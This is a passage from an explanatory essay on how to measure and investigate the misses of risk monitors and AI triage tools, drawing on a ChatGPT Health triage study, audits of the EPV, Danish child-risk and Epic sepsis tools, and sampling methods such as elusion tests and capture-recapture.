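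The press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It mentioned the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions, but not that only four vignettes were clear emergencies in the main test. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) gives the count for each:

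| Vignette | Responses under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, usually in people with type 1 diabetes. The two asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 failures.

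If the 64 responses were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate would run from about 39% to 64%. But responses to the same vignette were similar, with an estimated correlation of about 0.62, so by the formula the 64 responses carry about as much information as six unrelated ones. Even six is generous, because the four vignettes describe only two illnesses. An interval based on the four vignettes' separate rates would run from 0% to 100%. Ramaswamy and colleagues did allow for clustering when they tested whether race, sex and the other variations mattered, but readers are likely to assume that the headline rate applies to emergencies in general.

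Before publication, a reviewer for the journal objected that the variations hardly changed the answers, so "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" (*Peer Review File*, 2026). By then the researchers had added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 responses to them. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates the rate among real users, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

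The study also found that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses to clear non-urgent cases. Letters are not probabilities, so nobody can calculate a calibration slope from them, but answers that cluster towards the middle resemble predictions with a slope above 1.

### What the replication changed

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the result came from the question format. The original prompt required a single-letter answer, told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they gave the vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

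They used only the reference version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man with no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. They also rewrote each one in a patient's style, keeping the facts the same, and had a physician check the rewrites. Two language models then turned the free-text answers into letters. On the four emergency vignettes, the six models together under-triaged this often:

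| Wording of the question | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

The free-text answers look worse partly because of the scoring. In the patient-style version, every answer that counted as under-triage recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, and many were conditional. For the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scoring rule counted the main recommendation, which was C, even though a patient with a meter who followed this advice might have ended up in the emergency department an hour later.

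Format had an even larger effect on a separate asthma vignette, which language models had written under a physician's direction, and there it worked in the opposite direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put it to five models 25 times in each format:

| Model | Emergency care recommended, as a letter | Emergency care recommended, in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
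| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

One model went from 0% to 100% on a single case when only the form of the answer changed, so a failure rate measured in one format may not hold in another. Models looked better with letter answers on the original emergency vignettes, so letters don't always make them look worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concede that each format produces a new answer, so their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

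They also point out that ChatGPT Health itself under-triaged only one of the four reference versions, or 25%. That figure is at least as fragile as the 52%. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma vignette, and the exception happened to be the reference version. If it had under-triaged that version too, the rate would have been 50%.

NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's defence that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company keeps updating the model. Both points are fair, but the asthma failures still matter. In one response, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A patient who followed that advice could have waited a day or more during a worsening attack.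 Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a case.

The physician who audited the replication disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. If that view is right, most of the 33 failures should not have been counted as failures. The physicians on each side also co-wrote the study they were judging for, so judgments from a panel of emergency doctors who worked on neither study would be more useful than another thousand chatbot responses.

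If the original physicians' standard is right, the asthma result is fairly strong because of the same repetition that makes the 52% so weak. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong answer to the asthma scenario in 28 of 32 attempts, too often to be easily explained by chance. It probably had a systematic fault with attacks like this one, in that format, in January 2026. How far the fault extended is unknown. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports much lower rates of under-triage for three newer chatbots on high-risk respiratory questions: 4 of 50 for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. These were different products and questions, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI fixed anything.

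The study's other alarming result concerned a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. Adding test results to the prompt made the banner appear less often in one case and more often in another. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms and in none when it added normal test results. In a case of suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant had failed, it appeared in all 16 responses with test results and in only seven without them.

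Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the banner as inverted relative to risk, because it appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind and for three of the other eight. With so few vignettes, a difference at least that large in that direction would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The banner never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, which is a better-supported finding and still a serious one.

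### Faults that nobody needed a tragedy to find

People can find serious faults without waiting for a notorious miss. The Basque police use the EPV, a 20-item questionnaire, to assess violence by a partner. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) re-examined figures that the EPV's developers published in 2009, covering 1,081 reported cases, of which the police had labelled 269 severe. At the recommended high-risk cut-off of 10 points, the questionnaire identified 129 of the severe cases and missed the other 140, or 52%. It classified 73.1% of all cases correctly, while calling every case non-severe would have been correct for 75.1%.

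The developers had reported the trade-off and considered it a reasonable balance. A cut-off of 8 would have caught about 65% of the severe cases, or some 46 more, but would have raised about 133 more false alarms. The EPV's problem is therefore weak discrimination combined with a debatable threshold. Calibration doesn't apply, because a total of 10 points isn't a probability. The figures may also overstate the EPV's accuracy, since the developers chose the 20 items using the same cases on which they tested them. The police labelled each case by the violence that had already happened, so the 52% doesn't measure how often the questionnaire fails to predict a later attack.

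*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) audits a Danish tool that scores reports about children at risk of maltreatment from 1 to 10. Two municipalities had tried it on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019. The researchers had no data on what happened to the children, but they had obtained the tool's formula through a freedom of information request, so they could test how it scored hypothetical children.

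The formula gives a large weight to age. Being 17 instead of newborn adds about 0.19 to the underlying score, almost exactly as much as a report of physical or sexual abuse. If the authorities receive one report that a parent abuses drugs or alcohol, and the family has no earlier history, the formula gives a newborn a 6 and a 17-year-old a 10, even though the newborn depends far more on that parent. In the trial, the tool gave a 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect. The social worker had rated the child 9 and did not change that rating.

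The usual subgroup test might not have caught this fault. The developers counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the authorities placed the child outside the home, started a preventive measure or received another serious report. All of these depend on somebody noticing the maltreatment, and Danish authorities receive more reports about teenagers than about small children, who often can't describe what is happening to them. The tool may have predicted official action accurately at every age and still have underestimated the danger to babies. A high score could also prompt a social worker to intervene, and the intervention would count as evidence that the score was right.

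The audit was possible because it did not need outcome data. Without that data, Hansen and colleagues could show that the scores were implausible, but not how many children the tool would have missed.

The Epic sepsis model is an older example in which researchers did have the outcomes. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its maker had reported, and its calibration was poor.

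Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their hospital. In 2022, the company released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Epic thereby conceded that scores accurate in one place may not be accurate in another, which no single missed patient could have established.

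## Finding the misses that nobody reported

Andrew Wong and colleagues could measure how often the Epic sepsis model missed cases because they knew the outcome of every hospital stay, including those with no alert. Most operators don't have that information. They learn of a miss when somebody complains, sues or dies, so they undercount misses, and the ones they know about are unrepresentative.

Suppose the operator of the imaginary monitor hears about 7 of its 20 misses. It knows of 87 serious cases, of which the monitor caught 80, so it calculates a sensitivity of 92% instead of the true 80%. The seven probably also differ from the other 13. Say eight of the 20 people ended up in hospital, and the operator hears about six of them but only one of the other 12. Hospital cases then make up 86% of the misses it knows about, compared with 40% of all misses. An investigator looking for a pattern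 in the seven may mostly learn which kinds of harm people notice.

### Why the records are incomplete

*Verification bias* arises when people check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones. Doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only for men whose blood test is above a certain level, for example, so they find few of the cancers below it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

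| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. Scaling up the cancer counts for both normal and abnormal scans to include people who weren't biopsied gives 67 of 117 caught, or 57%.

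This correction assumes that the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy were typical of all 400. If doctors chose them for their worrying symptoms, the correction overestimates the number of misses. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a safer design. The researchers followed up the first 92 low-risk children to enrol but not the next 113, so a child's symptoms did not affect who was chosen.

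Even with a good choice of people, one miss more or less can change the corrected estimate a lot when there are few misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer among the 40 instead of two would raise the estimated sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also re-examined a real study of a cervical cancer test, which had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding one missed cancer would have reduced that to 70%.

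Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome, a problem known as *selective labels*. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have returned for trial, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child protection, researchers see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for children whose cases the authorities chose to investigate. If the authorities wrongly dismiss a report, the placement records won't show the mistake.

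Selective labels also make it hard to judge a new system from old records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of loan-approval software. Suppose the software would approve 700 applicants, of whom loan officers had approved 650, and 30 of those 650 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 50 would have defaulted, so the software would have approved between 30 and 80 people who default. Getting a single figure requires further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the assumption that, among applicants with the same recorded details, the officers' decisions were unrelated to who would default. This is doubtful if the officers also relied on information they didn't record.

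Outcomes also take time to appear. If half of the harm becomes known within three months, an operator who counts misses after three months will find at most 10 of the 20. If the operator then compares this spring's cases with last year's, the monitor will seem to have improved.

Preventing harm distorts the records in the opposite direction. If responders prevent the harm in 40 of the 80 serious cases the monitor flags, the records will show 40 caught and 20 missed, a sensitivity of 67%. Developers who retrain the monitor on those records would train it to treat cases like those 40 as harmless.

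### Checking a random sample

The simplest way to look for unreported misses is to draw cases at random from the low-risk pool and find out how they ended. Lawyers in the United States use this method in lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents. Software often sorts the documents first, so nobody reads most of the ones it rejects. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the rejected documents and count the relevant ones. Courts sometimes require the test. In 2023, the court in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* ordered Deal Genius to run one on the documents its search terms had left out, according to the decision published by FindLaw.

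Elusion is the lawyers' name for the false omission rate. An operator can estimate it for a monitor in four steps:

1. List every case the monitor labelled low-risk in a stated period, ending long enough ago for the outcomes to have appeared.
2. Have a computer draw the sample, and don't swap out cases that are hard to trace.
3. Find out how each case ended, using the same method for all of them and people who don't know the scores.
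4. Multiply the share that turned out serious by the size of the pool, and report the estimate with a confidence interval.

The third step is harder for someone checking a monitor than for a lawyer. A lawyer can tell whether a document is relevant by reading it, but reading a conversation can show only that somebody made a threat, not whether they carried it out.

Rarity is a bigger obstacle. The imaginary monitor's pool has 20 misses among 94,925 cases, so a random sample of 3,000 contains 0.6 misses on average:

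| Misses in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses in the pool | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 32 | 72% |
| 2 | 11% | 63 | 56% |

No possible sample would produce estimates that match the true figures of 20 misses and 80% sensitivity. The sample will most likely contain no misses, which an operator might report as a success. But by the 3/n rule, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 is still compatible with about 95 misses in the pool, which would mean a sensitivity of only 46%. The operator would have to follow up about half of the pool to find ten misses on average.

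Lawyers have an easier task because relevant documents are more common, but their estimates are still rough. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Reviewers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 that the software rejected, an elusion rate of 0.67%. This implies that the software found an estimated 67% of the relevant documents, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. Ahmadia and colleagues attribute the wide interval to the rarity of relevant documents, not poor sampling. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells document-review software and would benefit if courts accepted wide intervals, but the arithmetic supports their explanation.

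Copying a popular sample size from legal review would be dangerous here. Many lawyers came to favor samples of exactly 2,399 documents because that number gives a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains. That margin is nearly 100 times the imaginary monitor's false omission rate, and a sample of 2,399 cases from its pool would contain half a miss on average.

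Another habit is "accept on zero", in which a review passes if a sample contains no relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns against repeating this test until it succeeds. With a sample of 3,000, a monitor that left 40 misses in its pool, twice as many as expected, would pass about 28% of the time. Given three tries, the same monitor would pass at least once about 63% of the time. An operator should therefore publish every audit, including failed ones.

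### Sampling near the threshold

An operator can find more misses for the same effort by looking where they are most likely to be. Suppose half of the 20 misses are among the 5,000 low-risk cases with the highest scores. A sample of 3,000 drawn only from those cases would contain six misses on average, ten times as many as a random sample of the whole pool. (With the scores used earlier, only about a quarter of the misses would be there, and the sample would contain about three.)

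The rate of six misses in 3,000 cases is much higher than the rate for the whole pool, so the operator has to weight the misses. An *inverse-probability weight* is 1 divided by a case's chance of selection. Each of the 5,000 cases had a 60% chance of selection, so each miss in the sample counts as 1.67 misses, and the six together give an estimate of ten.

That estimate is right for the 5,000 cases but leaves out the ten misses among the other 89,925. Weighting can't correct for this, because those cases had no chance of being selected. They include all the confident misses, which are the most likely to show that the lowest scores are wrong. An operator that audits only cases near its threshold could report for years that all its misses are borderline.

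Splitting the sample helps only a little:

| Part of the pool | Cases | Sampled | Weight | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 5 |
| All other scores | 89,925 | 500 | 180 | 0.06 |

On average this design gives the right total of 20, but about 95% of such audits would find no misses among the lower scores and estimate a total of around ten. Nearly all the rest would find one, which adds 180 to the estimate. The 500 cases are still worth checking because they could reveal a very common fault, such as the monitor giving its lowest score to every conversation in one language.

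People who work on document review disagree about how much to worry about such blind spots. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend checking low-ranked documents for them. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, report that when their method had found nearly all the relevant documents, it had also found nearly all of those on each sub-topic. But their software keeps learning from reviewers' decisions until it can hardly find any more relevant documents. A monitor that scores each conversation once gets no such feedback about the cases it leaves unflagged, so their result offers only weak reassurance about monitors of this kind.

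### Outside records and a second source

Sampling the low-risk pool can't find serious cases that never reached the monitor. In the earlier example, 25 cases never reached it, and it failed to flag another 20. Lawyers have a similar problem when they measure only one stage of a document review. In one Virginia lawsuit, a party reported that its software had found 81% of the relevant documents. People then read the documents the software selected, and an independent assessment suggested they recognised only about 70% of the relevant ones. Grossman and Cormack therefore estimated that the whole process found about 57% of the relevant documents.

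An operator can cover both groups by comparing a list of everyone the system was meant to protect with outside records, such as death registers, hospital admissions or police reports. This takes far less work per case than following people up individually. It also covers people at every score, so it can find confident misses. But even a low rate of matching errors matters when the outcome is rare. If the comparison wrongly links one harmless case in 10,000 to somebody else's record, it adds nine or ten false misses to the monitor's 20 real ones. Somebody should check each match by hand before counting it as a miss.

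Outside records are also incomplete, and a second source can show by how much. This method is called *capture-recapture*, because biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose hospital records reveal ten of the monitor's misses and complaints from families reveal eight, with four cases in both. The hospital records contain half of the cases that families complained about. If they also contain half of all the misses, the total is 20:

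Estimated total = misses in the first source × misses in the second ÷ misses in both = 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

The two sources name 14 different cases, so about six misses remain unknown.

The calculation works only if appearing in one source doesn't affect a case's chance of appearing in the other. Families are probably more likely to complain when somebody has been in hospital. If that raised the overlap from four cases to six, the estimate would fall to about 13. Chance could also change the overlap, and an overlap of three would give an estimate of 27, while five would give 16. The estimate also leaves out cases where the victim told nobody, because they have no chance of appearing in either source.

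Despite these problems, related estimates can help when an operator can collect more data. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many relevant documents reviewers have yet to find, so they can decide when to stop. A more cautious version uses the 95% confidence interval instead of the best estimate. Both versions worked well in simulations, but they required a special way of choosing documents for review, and an operator relying on complaints can't choose which cases it hears about.

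### When the auditors miss things too

All of these methods depend on somebody recognising a serious case, and people often disagree about which cases are serious. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if two competent reviewers each mark 100 documents in a collection as relevant, they will agree on only about 67. When serious cases are rare, even very careful auditors can produce misleading totals. If they wrongly call one harmless case in 1,000 serious, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false misses and 0.6 real ones. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss.

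Auditors can also overlook real misses, especially when serious cases are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, called blasts, in pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the students missed 51% of the blasts. Majority votes missed even more, because the average student was wrong about a blast more often than right.

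Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. (Two of them work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.) Everyone saw a stream of unlabelled pictures, 20% of which showed blasts. Mixed in with these were pictures whose answers the researchers knew, and users received feedback only on those. Users were randomly assigned to four groups, which differed in two ways:

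- Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the pictures with feedback.
- Users either answered yes or no, or gave a probability that the picture showed a blast.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of blasts with either kind of answer. When blasts made up 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The unlabelled pictures were the same in both cases, so the feedback had changed how readily people said "blast".

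The researchers also tried combining nine people's answers and correcting the probabilities afterwards. The correction fits a straight line to the log odds, as the calibration slope does, using the pictures with known answers. These are the results with 20% blasts in the feedback:

| Labels | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% |
| Nine people, each person's probabilities corrected | about 55% |
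| Nine people, each person's probabilities and then the average corrected | about 9% |

Correcting each person's estimates separately made the results worse, perhaps because each person had seen too few pictures with known answers. The averages were then far too low. In one example, about 75% of the pictures with an average between 29% and 43% showed blasts, but all of them were classed as harmless because they fell below the 50% cut-off. Correcting the averages moved many of these pictures above the cut-off, while false alarms stayed at about 3%.

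The errors also affected an image classifier trained on the yes-or-no labels, which missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels themselves. A monitor trained on people's judgements can therefore learn to miss the cases those people overlook, and an audit by similar people may not reveal it.

These percentages may not apply to auditors who read conversations. Blasts were about 200 times as common in this experiment as serious cases are for the imaginary monitor, and looking at cells is a different task. If auditors missed 38% of serious cases, a random sample of 3,000 would reveal 0.4 misses on average instead of 0.6. Operators can measure how often auditors miss serious cases by hiding known ones in the audit sample. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases, one with serious cases at their natural rate for measuring performance and another with more of them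 for training. However, most known serious cases are ones that the monitor flagged or that became notorious. They are probably easier to recognise than the cases it missed, so auditors may do better on the test than in the audit.

### What an outsider can conclude

Outsiders usually can't run these checks, because the operator holds the cases. A journalist who has confirmed seven misses knows only that there were at least seven. If the operator also says how many serious cases the system caught in the same period, the journalist can calculate a maximum sensitivity, which would be 92% if it caught 80. To calculate even a minimum false omission rate, the journalist would need the number of cases the system labeled low-risk.

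Gemma Galdon runs Eticas, a nonprofit that has studied VioGén. In The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence*, she argues that when a man kills a woman who had a low risk score, Spain's Interior Ministry "cannot say, with confidence, 'This is an anecdote, and the system works'". She doesn't claim that the killing proves the system is broken, and a critic without the figures couldn't say that with confidence either. But only the ministry can supply the missing figures, so it is fair to expect more from it than from its critics.

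The ministry did not respond to The Markup. Juan José Medina Ariza, who studies crime at the University of Seville, told the outlet that published research on VioGén has been relatively positive. Critics object that the researchers who did those evaluations work on the tool with the government. Galdon wants independent audits, which could check both how the researchers counted misses and how many they found.

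Killings would be the easiest to audit, since few homicides go unrecorded. But VioGén also predicts non-fatal attacks, and the police learn about most of those only if the woman reports them. A woman who went to the police, received a low rating and got little help might not report the next attack, and her rating would look correct in the records. To find out how often this happens, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of the women rated low and ask them about any later attacks.

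## Reviewing the missed case

However an operator learns of a miss, somebody then has to work out why it happened. That person usually knows how the case ended and has a theory within minutes. An investigator who wants to know whether the theory is right should work in a fixed order:

1. Save the model version, the inputs and the threshold exactly as they were.
2. Rerun the case, several times if the output varies.
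3. Change one input at a time and record the new scores.
4. Find similar past cases, and check how the system scored them and how they ended.
5. Write down the suspected cause.
6. Test it on new cases, chosen before anyone has seen their scores.

### From one case to a suspected cause

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he knows where a colleague parks and will be waiting for her on Friday. He ends the message with "haha". The monitor scores the conversation at 0.01%, below its threshold of 0.2%, and on Friday he attacks her.

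The investigator starts by saving the model version, the text the model received, the threshold and the raw output, because any of these can disappear. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues ran most of their tests in March. In August they tried to repeat 17 trials that had left no answer, but they couldn't repeat six of them because the service they used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. In nine other trials, the chatbot had answered but the researchers' software had failed to read the label. They recovered those nine because they had kept the full responses.

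Next, the investigator runs the same conversation through the same version again. A different score could mean that the operator saved the wrong input, or that the output varies by chance, as it does with most language models. One rerun is not enough to tell which. A monitor that flags a conversation half the time will miss it three times in a row one time in eight. Weilnhammer and colleagues sent their messages to the available chatbots two more times. All three answers agreed in 91% of 1,400 sets, and taking the majority answer raised the share of emergencies recognised from 94.3% to only 94.9%. Chance variation between runs therefore explains few of the emergencies that those chatbots missed.

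In the imaginary case, twenty reruns all give 0.01%. The investigator then changes one thing at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| As the man wrote it | 0.01% |
| Without the colleague's name | 0.01% |
| With the threat moved to the start | 0.02% |
| Without "haha" | 0.6% |

Removing the word "haha" raises the score sixtyfold and takes it over the threshold. The monitor evidently gives laughter a lot of weight, but this may be appropriate, because most people who add "haha" to a threat are joking. A monitor that ignored the word would raise more false alarms. The score is too low only if more than 0.01% of threats with laughter are serious.

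Changing one input at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose the man had also said that this was a scene for his novel. Either the "haha" or the mention of the novel might have been enough to keep the score low, so removing only one would not have raised it. When no single change affects the score, the investigator should try changing two inputs at once.

To find out how dangerous such threats are, the investigator looks up 3,000 earlier conversations that combined a threat with laughter and scored 0.01%. If the scores were right, an average of 0.3 of them would be serious, and the chance of finding two or more would be about 4%. Follow-up finds two, not counting the case under review. The investigator suspects that the monitor gives laughter too much weight when somebody makes a threat, and records this as the suspected cause.

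### Why the cause needs new cases

The 4% chance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the investigator picked laughter after reading the conversation and could have picked something else. The man also wrote late at night, on a phone, in short sentences. Suppose an investigator checks 30 such features, none of which affects the accuracy of the scores, and each has a 4% chance of looking this bad through luck. If the features are unrelated, at least one will look this bad about two-thirds of the time.

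An investigator who works this way will usually find a "cause" even when nothing is wrong. An explanation can fit the missed case and still be wrong, so the last step is to test whether it also predicts what the monitor will do with cases the investigator has not seen.

The investigator predicts that the monitor will miss at least half of all serious threats that include laughter. A colleague then takes the next 20 such cases from police records, without looking at their scores. Taking them from the monitor's own flags would leave out every miss. The monitor misses 20% of serious cases overall, so if laughter makes no difference, it should miss about four of these 20. The chance of it missing 12 or more would be about one in 10,000. If it misses 12, the operator has good reason to look for a fix. If it misses four or five, the investigator should drop the explanation, however well it fits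 the original conversation.

The colleague has to choose the cases before seeing the scores because deciding which cases belong always takes judgement. Somebody who knows that the monitor caught a threat may decide that the "lol" in it wasn't really laughter and leave the threat out.

Twenty real cases may take years to collect. A quicker test is to ask people who don't know the theory to write 100 threats, then have the monitor score each one with and without laughter. This would show whether laughter affects the monitor's scores the same way in other conversations, but not whether the people who write such messages are dangerous.

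### Searching for other confident errors

Computer scientists call a case like this an *unknown unknown*, meaning one that a model gets wrong with high confidence. A low-confidence error is a *known unknown*. Sampling cases near the threshold mostly finds known unknowns and misses the unknown unknowns.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people on the internet to find web pages that two classifiers got wrong. The classifiers marked pages containing hate speech or adult content so that advertisers could avoid them. Workers earned a fifth of a cent for submitting a page and up to 50 cents if the classifier had got it wrong, with the largest payments for the most confident errors. Trusted reviewers checked the submissions. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, so the researchers set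 up a separate task for offensive pages that it had missed.

The researchers compared the submissions with a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores:

| Classifier | Errors in the random sample | Errors in the workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | just over 25% |

About a quarter of the errors the workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. The comparison somewhat favours the workers, because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. These percentages also don't show how often the classifiers failed in ordinary use, because the workers were looking for failures.

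Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on the pages the workers found. It learned to separate the wrongly passed pages from the wrongly flagged ones fairly well, which would be difficult if the errors had nothing in common. Some of the similarity may come from the workers, though, because someone who discovers one trick will probably submit several pages that use it.

If confident errors resemble each other, software can help to find them. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trained a model on pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The model could tell them apart by colour alone, so it confidently labelled a white dog as a cat. Their method for finding such errors first sorts the model's confident answers into groups with similar features and similar confidence. A person checks one case from each group, and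 the software then selects further cases for the person to check, more often from groups where errors have turned up but sometimes from groups that have hardly been checked. In the experiment, it soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and spent less time on white cats, which the model mostly got right.

The method also gives each group a short description, so an operator can use it to find the kinds of case the model handles badly as well as single errors. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) uses study behaviour and demographics to look for similar descriptions of students whose success a model confidently mispredicts, and suggests giving teachers typical examples. An operator should test any group found this way on new cases too.

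Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their method works no better than a blind search if the recorded features can't distinguish the errors from other cases. They also introduced most of the faults by removing certain kinds of examples from the training data, which probably made the errors easier to find. For a monitor, the rarity of errors is a bigger problem. Even in a group where one low-risk label in 100 is wrong, about 50 times the imaginary monitor's average, a person would need to check 69 cases to have an even chance of finding an error. Until someone found one, the software would have almost nothing to learn from.

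A known miss gives the search a starting point, since the operator can begin with the group that contains the missed conversation. The operator can also use the method proposed in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*. Software finds simple rules that imitate the model's confident answers, such as "a threat with laughter is harmless", and people then try to find cases where the rules are wrong. Operators that run small language models to save money have more reason to do this, since *Illuminating Blind Spots* describes such models as especially prone to confident errors.

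### Fifteen chatbots and 23 missed emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues examined every emergency that chatbots missed in their study, which makes the study a good example of how much a review can establish. They used GPT-5.4 to write 112 psychiatric vignettes, and a psychiatrist on the team checked them all. The vignettes covered 28 combinations of illness and danger, each at four levels of urgency. Another language model turned each vignette into a message from a patient or a relative. Fifteen chatbots then chose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care now.

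The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the 415 trials came from 28 vignettes and 15 chatbots. If the trials were independent, it would be about 4% to 8%. In all 23 cases the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, so it rated the person as needing help soon, but one level too low.

Each chatbot also rated its own confidence as low, medium or high. All 23 misses had a high rating, but so did 95.6% of all answers. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 misses would still have had a high rating about 36% of the time. An operator who sent only answers rated low or medium to a human reviewer would have caught none of these misses.

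The misses came from nine of the 28 emergency vignettes, and most of them involved one kind of danger. The design of the study makes it possible to work out the rates:

| Main danger | Emergency vignettes | Trials | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening mental state | 7 | 105 | 17 (16%) |
| Suicide | 6 | 89 | 0 |
| Anything else, such as violence or self-neglect | 15 | 221 | 6 (3%) |

One vignette described a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. Seven chatbots from four companies placed this person too low. If every trial had the same 5.5% risk of a miss, the chance that seven or more chatbots would miss any vignette would be about one in 5,000. Seven other chatbots, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, had no misses, while Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 4 Maverick together accounted for 14 of the 23.

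An ambiguous vignette could also mislead several chatbots at once, but ambiguity explains only some of the misses. The researchers asked 50 clinicians to rate the vignettes, and each vignette received five to eight ratings. Seventeen of the 23 misses came from vignettes that at least 75% of their raters considered emergencies. The panic vignette must be one of these, because the others produced only six misses in total. However, the clinicians were not necessarily experts in such cases. Only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and the researchers did not know the specialty of 38.

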